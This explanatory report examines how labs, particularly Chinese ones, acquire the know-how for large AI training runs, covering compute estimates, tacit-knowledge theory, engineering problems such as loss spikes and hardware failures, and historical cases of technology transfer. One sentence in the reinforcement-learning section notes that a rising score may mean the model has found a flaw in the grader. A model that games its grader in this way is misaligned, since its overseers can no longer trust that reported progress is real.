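# Chinese AI labs and the know-how of large training runs

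## What is a large training run, and what is tacit knowledge?

The know-how of large training runs is the practical engineering knowledge a laboratory needs, besides chips, data and money, to build a large AI model. American companies, above all OpenAI and Google, worked out much of it first and have published only part of it. Chinese laboratories have trained large models since 2021, and observers disagree about how they acquired this knowledge. Some believe Chinese engineers worked it out by trial and error, while others believe it reached China through published research, engineers who had worked abroad, or theft. The disagreement affects policy because a government that wants to slow the spread of AI can restrict chips, people or publication, and needs to know which of these matters.

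### How a training run works

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that start out random. A training run is the continuous process of fitting those numbers to data on a cluster of chips, and it lasts weeks or months. At each step, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, at every point in a batch of text. The software measures the error in these predictions, called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes it jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The run may recover by itself, or the team may have to resume from an earlier saved copy of the model.

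Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a work on the reliability of machine learning, reports that current datasets contain up to trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers turn the model into a useful assistant or agent. They show it examples of instructions with good responses, and they use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers and adjust the model towards those that score well.

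Compute, the amount of calculation that a run uses, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the standard estimate, which they credit to Kaplan and colleagues (2020):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's estimate was 3.14 × 10^23.

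How long this takes depends on the chips and on how well the team uses them. Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. No run achieves the peak, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run turns into useful model calculation. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would finish GPT-3's calculation in about nine days. At 20% they would need eighteen, so a team that knows how to keep its chips busy can finish the same run in the same time with fewer of them.

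Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. For these models, the rule applies only to the active parameters. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, lists 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training it therefore took about a fifth as much computation per token as training GPT-3, although DeepSeek-R1 has more parameters in total. The design also makes the engineering harder, because the system has to send each token to the right parameters while spreading the work evenly across the cluster.

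The final run is only part of the work. In testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cited the 2,788,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, which is about 58 days of continuous use of 2,000 chips. He pointed out that the figure covers only the last, successful pre-training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments that produced the insights behind it. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Much of what a lab knows about training therefore comes from using computing power, so know-how and computing power are harder to separate than people debating China often assume.

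### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The idea that skilled people know things they have not written down, and perhaps cannot, goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher of science. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) began with a cyclist who knows how to ride but cannot say how he keeps his balance, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. He later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", which is the best-known form of the idea.

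Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to the whole they make up. The cues are tacit because the person's attention is elsewhere, and turning attention to them spoils the performance. He applied this to intellectual skills as well as physical ones. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the list was useless to a student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside. An engineer who has to decide from an abnormal loss curve whether to stop a run is in a similar position.

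*Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics, summarises Polanyi's account of how such knowledge passes from one person to another, from his earlier book *Personal Knowledge*. An art that nobody can specify in detail has no written prescription, so people learn it by apprenticeship, and it is lost if one generation fails to practise it. The paper also points out an ambiguity in Polanyi's view. He could mean that the rules of a skill can work without being stated or, more strongly, that nobody could ever state them, and he seems to want both.

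But even the strong reading does not show that a learner needs a teacher. People teach themselves to ride bicycles, and the first person to ride one had nobody to learn from. Polanyi conceded something close to this in answering the objection that teachers convey skills in words. He replied that their instructions always leave a gap, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered for himself what the teacher could not tell him. If so, every successful transfer of a skill involves some rediscovery.

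The sociologist Harry Collins made it possible to study the idea case by case, starting with research in the 1970s on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that cannot be, or have not been, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This definition is much wider than Polanyi's because it includes knowledge that could be written down but has not been.

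Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he summarises in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, and science could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge is shared social judgement, and nobody can foresee how to make it explicit. Collins's example is a baker's sense of how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Very little of what a training engineer knows is somatic. Collective judgement may inform a lab's sense of which experiments are worth running, but a large part of training know-how looks relational. Collins says relational knowledge can easily be made explicit, at least a bit at a time.

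### Withheld, unwritten and learned by practice

Collins counts secrets as tacit because a person outside the laboratory experiences them like any other gap in knowledge. This definition is inconvenient for studying how know-how reached China, since secrets and skills spread very differently. It is better to distinguish three things and call only the last two "tacit".

Withheld knowledge could be written down in full, but its holders keep it secret. A guest on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, said in *What it takes to compete in AI* that outsiders still did not know the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 and that the large labs now did their research privately. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* notes that developers used to commonly release information about their training data. A single sentence can be enough to reveal a withheld fact. The same guest recalled that the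 programmer George Hotz had leaked GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design on a podcast.

Unwritten knowledge is knowledge that nobody has recorded, although nobody is hiding it. Collins describes two ways this happens. An expert may not realize which detail a newcomer lacks, while the newcomer does not know what to ask, or the expert may do something important without noticing it. His main case is a Moscow group that measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating. Western laboratories failed to match the results for about 20 years. A Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after an exchange of visits and a further week of work beside a Russian colleague. Some of the delay had other causes, including Western doubts about the accuracy of the Russian figures.

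The remaining kind comes only with practice, however much a person reads. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, describes people as acquiring tacit knowledge by doing the work and by collaborating with more experienced colleagues. In most trades people do both at once, so it is hard to tell which one they learn from. Chinese labs are interesting partly because some of them may have had the practice without more experienced colleagues to work with.

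Knowledge also moves between these categories. Collins notes that difficult procedures become routine as people mix, as science explains what practitioners had been doing without realizing it, and as someone packages the method so that others can use it without the skill. Open training software packages AI training methods in this way. A trick that only a handful of engineers had mastered in 2021 may be a default setting a few years later, so the date of any claim about know-how matters.

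### Four views of how labs acquire know-how

On one view, which extends Polanyi's idea of apprenticeship to the labour market, know-how passes only through people who already have it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, makes the milder claim that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop tacit expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. It adds that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, so many people could carry know-how to Chinese labs. If the strict view is right, a Chinese lab should succeed only after it has hired from, or had close contact with, a lab that succeeded earlier.

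A second group thinks that any able team with enough chips will learn by practice. This group usually cites Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* quotes him as wanting people who are "extremely passionate about technology" over people who rely on experience, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* describes the company as a training ground for talent. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, written after visits to several of them, says that their research culture produces engineers who are "excellent at the LLM building game", though less inclined to start new fields. These impressions and statements of hiring policy show that the engineers are good, but not where they learned their skills.

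Others hold that papers and open code contain most of what a lab needs. In Lawfare's *Can China Fast Follow on AI Forever*, the hosts of the podcast Latent Space discussed how the top labs' "secret sauce" leaks into newsletters and how much Chinese firms benefit from Western open source. They also expected a gap between closed and open models to persist. If this view is right, Chinese labs should do well where Western labs publish and struggle where they have stopped publishing.

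Finally, some regard compute as the real limit and expect know-how to follow it. Epoch AI argues that efficiency matters but probably cannot make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, and that richer labs can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They also found a "secret sauce" among smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. However, their dataset contains only finished models. A team that had the chips but could not keep a large run stable would not appear in it, and the analysis would count a successful team's skill as compute.

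These positions can each be partly true. A lab might read the basic method in a paper, learn to make it work through its own failed runs, and hire someone who knows a trick the paper omitted. It is therefore more useful to ask how a particular lab acquired a particular piece of know-how.

### Three tests of indigenous know-how

Know-how is indigenous, in the sense used here, if a country's labs worked it out themselves. Three questions help to decide whether a given piece qualifies:

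- Was it absent from public sources when the lab began to use it?
- Had the lab's staff worked at a place that already had it?
- Did outsiders later adopt it?

The question about public sources separates what a lab discovered from what it read, but it doesn't account for what a lab can learn just from knowing that a rival has succeeded. A physicist told Collins that a helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing that it can work. Epoch AI describes a similar "four minute mile" effect in AI, where one lab's breakthrough leads others to put a lot of effort into the same thing. A lab in that position still does the engineering itself, but it avoids the risk of searching for something that doesn't exist.

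Staff histories can help show whether people carried know-how from one lab to another. These histories are often public, at least for people named on a paper, but one with no relevant former employer does not rule out a conversation at a conference or a stolen file. A former job at Google also does not prove that anyone at Google knew the method in question, or that the former employee did.

Later adoption by other labs is evidence that a method was new to the rest of the world, which is slightly different from being indigenous. If a Chinese lab rediscovers a way to prevent loss spikes that OpenAI has used in secret for years, the know-how is indigenous, but OpenAI will not adopt it from the Chinese lab, and perhaps nobody will. A lack of adoption is therefore weak evidence against indigenous know-how, while adoption is strong evidence for it, because competitors seldom take up a method they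 already have. Adoption by closed labs is also likely to go unreported. Epoch AI remarks that rich labs can copy poorer ones, especially those that release their models openly, but a closed lab has no reason to announce that it has done so.

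## What does a team need to know that papers leave out?

In 2021, engineers at Meta set out to match GPT-3 and share the result with other researchers. They largely copied the settings in OpenAI's paper on the model, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run, and they had Nvidia's open training code, Megatron. Even so, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures alone forced staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. OpenAI's paper left out much of what the engineers had to work out, and other teams have met similar gaps at every stage of a run.

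### Choosing settings from small trials

A lab can usually afford its largest run only once, so it has to choose the number of parameters, the amount of text and many other settings from trials that use a tiny fraction of the compute. The usual method is a scaling law, a curve that engineers fit to small runs and extend to the planned size. Meta's engineers describe theirs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and fitted the curve

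best number of tokens = A × (compute)^α

with α at about 0.53. They then extended it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3,800 times the largest trial. The curve pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built one with 405 billion parameters. Errors grow over such a distance. If α were wrong by 0.05, the predicted number of tokens would be out by about half, since 3,800^0.05 is roughly 1.5. Fortunately for Meta, performance changes little around the best size when the budget is large, so a somewhat wrong choice costs little.

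Other settings carry over less well, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high makes the loss explode. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a guide from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, recommends trying a range of rates over a few hundred steps and picking one just below the point where training breaks down.

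Foreman also records how trials misled his team. The team compared optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into parameter changes, over 1,000 steps and found that Muon did best and SophiaG did worst. In long runs with batches 128 times larger, SophiaG reached the lowest loss, while Muon became unstable after about 1.1 trillion tokens. At 80 billion parameters, every learning rate the team had picked from its trials failed within about a dozen steps, although the trials had used the full-size model. The optimiser whose range of learning rates had looked safest failed first. Foreman blames low-precision arithmetic at that model width, and he recommends raising the learning rate slowly at the start and capping the size of each parameter change.

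### Splitting the model and rounding the numbers

A frontier model does not fit on one chip. Foreman counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter for plain training with 32-bit numbers: four for the parameter, four for its gradient (the direction and size of the change it needs) and eight for running averages that the optimiser keeps. At that rate, Llama 3's 405 billion parameters need about 6.5 terabytes, the combined memory of 81 H100 chips, before the chips process any text.

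Engineers therefore split the work in several ways at once. For the main part of the Llama 3 run, Meta split each layer across 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 groups, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text, using 16,384 chips in total (8 × 16 × 128). Meta published these numbers, but a team with a different network or model needs different ones. Chips that share a layer exchange data constantly and usually have to be in the same server, while the links between copies can be slower. The first group of layers needs extra memory and the last needs extra computation, so Meta removed one layer from each. Its engineers also wrote software to predict the memory use and speed of possible layouts. They reached 41% utilisation on 16,384 chips, compared with 43% on half as many. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are also split across chips.

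Problems with numerical precision are harder to notice. Chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but less precisely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format keeps only eight significant binary digits. A gradient is a sum of many small contributions, some of which would be lost this way, so Meta added up Llama 3's gradients in 32 bits. Its engineers also compared the training loss under different ways of splitting the model, which should have made no real difference, and fixed several numerical faults they found this way. A reader told only that a model "used bfloat16" would not know which sums needed more precision.

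### The data mixture

Meta also used small trials to choose its mix of training text, then changed the mix during the run. Its engineers raised the share of mathematics and non-English text, added recent web pages, and used less text from sources they had come to consider poor. Outside events can also prompt changes. The team behind *BLOOM* (2022), an open multilingual model, added 25 billion tokens of repeated text after other researchers published revised scaling laws during the run.

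The choice of training data affects the stability of a run as well as the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because those parts tended to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Foreman advises mixing the sources within every batch, because a model that sees them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. In his longest run, the loss dropped each time the mixture changed. This doesn't necessarily mean the model improved, since the new mixture may simply have been easier to predict.

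### Loss spikes and the OPT-175B run

The OPT-175B run used 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and Meta released a 114-page logbook by the engineers on call. Several times the loss shot up and did not come back down. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate.

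The team still had to decide which copy to restart from. A later copy might already contain the fault, but an earlier one would lose more work. They noticed that around the time of a divergence, the outputs of the model's last layer grew and the loss scaler fell to zero. The loss scaler is a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, and the software reduces it when numbers grow too large. The team therefore chose copies at which the scaler was still at least 1 and after which the outputs would shrink. They also lowered the cap on gradients from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run. They tried a simpler optimiser, but it soon stopped making progress, and resetting the scaler cured only some of the divergences.

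By 2024, Meta had largely eliminated training instability. The Llama 3 team saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct a divergence. For stability, it started with batches of 4 million tokens, then raised them to 8 million and later 16 million. The paper describes the method but does not show how much each part contributed, so a team whose own run failed at another size would have to find out what to change.

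### Failed chips and the arithmetic of large clusters

In most large runs, all the chips work in step, so one failure stops everything. Zhang and colleagues replaced over 100 servers and estimate that hardware failures caused more than 70 automatic restarts, in addition to the 35 manual ones. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, finds over 40 interruptions in one two-week period of Meta's records. Lockwood estimates that the run did useful work only 52–59% of the time.

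Llama 3 ran on 16 times as many chips as OPT. In 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs (the AI chips themselves), 72 from the GPUs' memory, 54 from software bugs and 35 from network switches and cables. But the cluster did useful training more than 90% of the time, and only three interruptions needed significant work by hand. Software did much of what the OPT engineers had done at night. *HLAT* (2024) isolates part of this effect in a trial of Amazon's own chips. The system was up 77.83% of the time without automatic recovery and 98.81% with it.

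Larger clusters make the problem harder. Llama 3's 419 failures in 54 days amount to one every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 30 minutes. To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If S is the time needed to save, M the average time between failures and T the interval between saves, the share of time lost is roughly

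S/T + T/(2M)

because a failure wipes out half an interval of work on average. The loss is smallest when

T = √(2 × S × M)

which is the formula that John Young published in 1974. The share lost is then √(2S/M). Every failure also costs a restart, during which nothing trains. The table below assumes a save of 24 seconds, about what Foreman measured for a 20-billion-parameter model, and a restart of 10 minutes.

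| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 49 minutes | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 12 minutes | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 16% | 33% |

The share of training time lost to saving grows with the square root of the number of chips, but engineers can reduce it. Foreman's team copied the model to ordinary memory and wrote it to disk in the background, which cut the pause from 23.6 seconds to 5.4. In the bottom row of the table, that would cut the 16% to about 8%. The team's first version overloaded the network that the training was using and crashed the job.

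Restarts are the worse problem because the time lost to them grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to recover, only 8 minutes in 18 were left for training, or 44%. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the others continue. The repaired group fetches the current parameters from the other groups and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This cut the stall after each failure to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Meta used only 256 chips to test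 whether the method harms the model, so its safety at full size is an extrapolation.

The table's assumption of a constant failure rate per chip is also too simple. A Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, that rate would mean one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, whereas Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes. Smaller jobs can fail more often than the table predicts. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, compared with 49 hours in the table. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's fault-handling system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, although such counts can include faults that never stop a job. A team therefore has to learn how its own cluster fails, and experience with 16,000 chips only partly prepares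 it for 100,000.

### Silent errors and the training of GPT-4.5

Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without crashing, so the errors can spread through the model before engineers know that something is wrong. On the 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers used the position of those parameters to identify the server that held them. They later wrote a test that repeats a small training job on one server in exactly the same way, so that any difference between the results exposes a fault.

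The cause can also be software. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later published a conversation with the people who had trained it. Another of Lockwood's pages, *GPT-4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, saying that the model needed more compute than one cluster could supply, so OpenAI had to train across several. The team first did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk. The real run still began so slowly that at one point it was projected to take about two years to finish. Engineers shortened that time by fixing problems while the model trained.

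One fault at OpenAI was easy to dismiss because it caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps. The cause was a bug in torch.sum, a basic function for adding numbers in PyTorch, the open software that most labs build on. The AI company Timewell explains in a column that the function read the wrong memory only for certain patterns of data, in a rarely used part of its code. OpenAI mostly used its own faster code and fell back on PyTorch for unusual cases. Its engineers had suspected their own code, which was more complicated, and considered torch.sum the least likely cause on their list. The bug explained several symptoms that had looked unrelated.

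Anyone could read the faulty function, but finding the bug took the habit of investigating a rare crash even when the run seemed healthy. That habit takes time, because most large runs look wrong at some point. When asked how often things looked really bad and then turned out fine, a member of the team said about half the time. These accounts come from the company and were given after the run had succeeded, so they probably leave out some mistakes.

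*OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training, also reports that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. Much of what the original team had worked out was already in OpenAI's software. A new lab would have to write or find equivalent software before it could manage with so few people.

### Withheld, unwritten or learned by practice

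The table sorts these items by what mainly keeps them from outsiders. Most contain something of the other kinds as well.

| Item | Main kind | What outsiders could read by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and amount of text | Withheld | Meta's method and fitted curve |
| Learning rate, batch size and optimiser | Withheld | Settings of open models, ways of running trials |
| Data mixture | Withheld | Kinds of change that teams made, fewer exact proportions |
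| Splitting the model across chips | Unwritten | Meta's layouts, open training code |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Unwritten | Which sums Meta kept in 32 bits |
| Recovery from failed hardware | Unwritten | Failure counts, open software for automatic restarts |
| Loss spikes | Learned by practice | OPT's warning signs and remedies |
| Silent errors | Learned by practice | Meta's test for faulty servers |
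| Deciding when to go back to a saved copy | Learned by practice | A few logbooks |

A closed lab could disclose its settings and data proportions in a page. Layouts and recovery procedures take longer to explain, and much of that knowledge is in scripts that nobody has had a reason to clean up for outsiders. Knowledge that takes practice is harder to classify, because the OPT team wrote down its rule for choosing a restart point. But the rule relied on the loss scaler, which engineers rarely need with bfloat16 because that format covers a much wider range of values than float16. A later team could understand the rule and still have to find other warning signs for its own run.

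One person is unlikely to know everything in the table. In the interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli said that a lab needs experts in algorithms, systems engineering and hardware, and that someone at OpenAI might have unique ideas without knowing the rest. His co-host Shawn Wang added that managing large clusters takes hard-won expertise that may be specific to one lab's installation. If so, a single recruit or a stolen set of parameters would give a rival only part of what it needs.

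### What public guides have written down

Developers have released complete logbooks of their training runs only "on rare occasions", according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from a Spanish team. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) collects the known examples, including those for BLOOM, OPT-175B and the Chinese model GLM-130B, and recommends them as among the best sources on instability. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* use OPT's code to teach students how to test a job before starting it.

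More recent public material contains more instructions and ready-made software. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter run on 480 chips in which hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use and swapped one in whenever something broke. Foreman's guide gives the commands to reserve 522 servers, train on 512 and have software automatically replace any that fail. It also covers hangs, in which a job stops without reporting an error. On a Friday night in May 2026, with nobody watching, one of his jobs stopped producing output after step 37. After 30 minutes, the software killed the job, guessed which server to replace and restarted the run.

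A reader of these guides can avoid many of the OPT team's mistakes, but Foreman's results suggest that the guides do not yet make a large run routine. His team had one of the world's largest supercomputers and all the published literature. It finished training a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens, but its best 20-billion-parameter run had covered only 13% of the planned text, and its 80-billion-parameter run was still listed as failed at step 14. Meta had finished a model more than twice the size of that last one in early 2022. The comparison is unfair to Argonne in one respect, because its machine uses Intel chips and the team had to adapt software written mainly for Nvidia's. K2 shows that a small open team can do better without that extra work, although a run on 480 chips has few of the problems that Meta met at 100,000.

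### The shift to reinforcement learning

Most of this know-how concerns pre-training, which is no longer the only stage that uses a lot of compute. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built with its existing pre-training method. One reason for change, according to a speaker in OpenAI's own conversation about the model, is that the company had become limited in some respects more by data than by compute. Labs have since moved a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning.

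Pre-training uses text that exists before the run starts, while reinforcement learning trains the model on its own scored answers. A team therefore has to produce many tasks and a grader that gives high scores only to answers that solve them. The chips have to generate the answers as well as train the model on them, and because answers vary greatly in length, some chips may sit idle until the longest ones finish. A rising score can mean that the model is improving or that it has found a flaw in the grader, and somebody has to read the answers to find out which.

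Splitting the model across chips, choosing number formats and recovering from hardware failures matter as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, because both update a large model on a cluster. Experience in mixing web text or getting a pre-training run through loss spikes helps less. The tasks and graders that reinforcement learning adds are also easier to withhold, since a company can keep the ones it makes in-house. A lab that started pre-training late had less to catch up on in reinforcement learning, because the leaders were also beginning to learn how to do it at scale.

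Llama 3's post-training gives a small example of such know-how. Meta trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Some formatting symbols appeared in both answers, so training pushed their probability up and down at once. The engineers suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, so they left those symbols out of the calculation. Advice about methods can go out of date faster than such fixes. In 2024, Meta preferred direct preference optimisation to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm because it needed less compute and worked better in the company's tests. A lab that treated that preference as settled would have prepared for the wrong kind of post-training.

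## Did other technologies spread without personal contact?

Three of the best-known studies of how older technologies spread cover a laser, a measurement on crystals, and nuclear weapons. They show that personal contact helps, but they also include several teams that succeeded without it. Studies of older technologies provide much of the support for the view that know-how passes only through people who already have it.

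### The TEA laser

In January 1970, British physicists read in New Scientist that a Canadian defence laboratory had built a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much above half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser instead of along it. Physicists called the device the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost of the equipment at £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built one of the simpler kind could build another in a few days.

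In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. He had found the British groups by asking each one to name others, which could have missed anyone working alone, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations. He found no one building the laser alone.

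These laboratories could read about the laser in journals, preprints and internal reports. The first journal article came out in June 1970, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none that Collins spoke to succeeded. Those who got one working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

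Some omissions from the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles proved the laser worked without giving readers enough information to reproduce it. Other omissions were accidental. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a builder who has only a circuit diagram and naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A builder who had seen a working laser would make a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

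Contact could also pass on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group shaped them roughly with templates and a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins thought the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its British peers, but the universities saw each other as competitors.

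The study covers only about eighteen months, during which nobody reported an outright refusal when they asked to visit another laboratory. Groups that could telephone an expert had little reason to work alone, so the lack of lone successes is weak evidence about what would have happened without help. Collins did not claim that contact was necessary, and wrote that a laboratory could reinvent the device without reading anything. He noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one had built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. By his dates, the Canadians had that version in autumn 1968 and kept it secret until 1970, so the other two seem to have succeeded before there was anything to read. But government laboratories had private links with one another, so this may not have been pure rediscovery.

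### Measuring the quality of sapphire

The sapphire measurements are harder to explain if practice is enough, because Western groups went so long without success. Physicists wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The Moscow group had reported a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million, and a higher Q means the crystal rings for longer. To measure it, experimenters hang a small cylinder of sapphire from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and time how long the vibration takes to fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread or the clamp makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's own.

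The Glasgow team had used steel piano wire and long suspensions, and pumped out the air for two and a half hours before each run. Their Russian colleague used fine Chinese silk and a very short suspension. He also accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, which halved the pumping time and let him try more arrangements. The thread needed a trace of grease, which he sometimes supplied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose.

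Most of this could have gone into a paper, and some of it had. The Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book, but not how much to use. One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins that he judged the amount by the band of grease left on the crystal. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012), a philosophical criticism of Collins, objects that he blurs the difference between a process and a person's knowledge of it. The Glasgow physicists illustrate that difference, because they could explain why grease reduces friction but still had to learn how much to apply.

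The head of the Glasgow team thought patience was the main lesson. His group used to accept a poor reading after a morning's work, but the Russian would make small changes to the settings for days before he believed one. The visits also convinced the team that the Moscow figures were real. The team still believed this after three weeks of failure with 20 different suspensions on a Russian crystal. The Russian then checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

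In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with tungsten wire. An American group had obtained high values in glass by an entirely different method. Contact therefore helped Glasgow, but it was not the only way to obtain such results. The long delay is also a poor measure of how hard rediscovery was, because Western doubts caused part of it.

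### Judgement in the design of nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die out and the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. A later generation could build bombs again, but it would have to reinvent some of the work even if it had the old drawings.

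MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a later version of the study, reports interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s, designers simulated explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines. The programs left out some of the physics, and full tests were few and expensive, so designers had to judge which results to trust. They considered a prediction good if the energy released came within 25% of it. New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the United States had only about fifty good ones in the late 1980s. One designer tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but could not.

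These designers had a motive to stress judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but adds that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement. He also concedes that the designers mostly knew advanced weapons, in which small changes are more likely to ruin the result than in larger, simpler bombs.

The first atomic bombs took far more work than physicists had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that the bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. They spent much of their time on practical problems, such as casting explosives without cracks and setting them off at the same instant all around the plutonium so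 that the blast squeezed it evenly.

### How long later weapons programmes took

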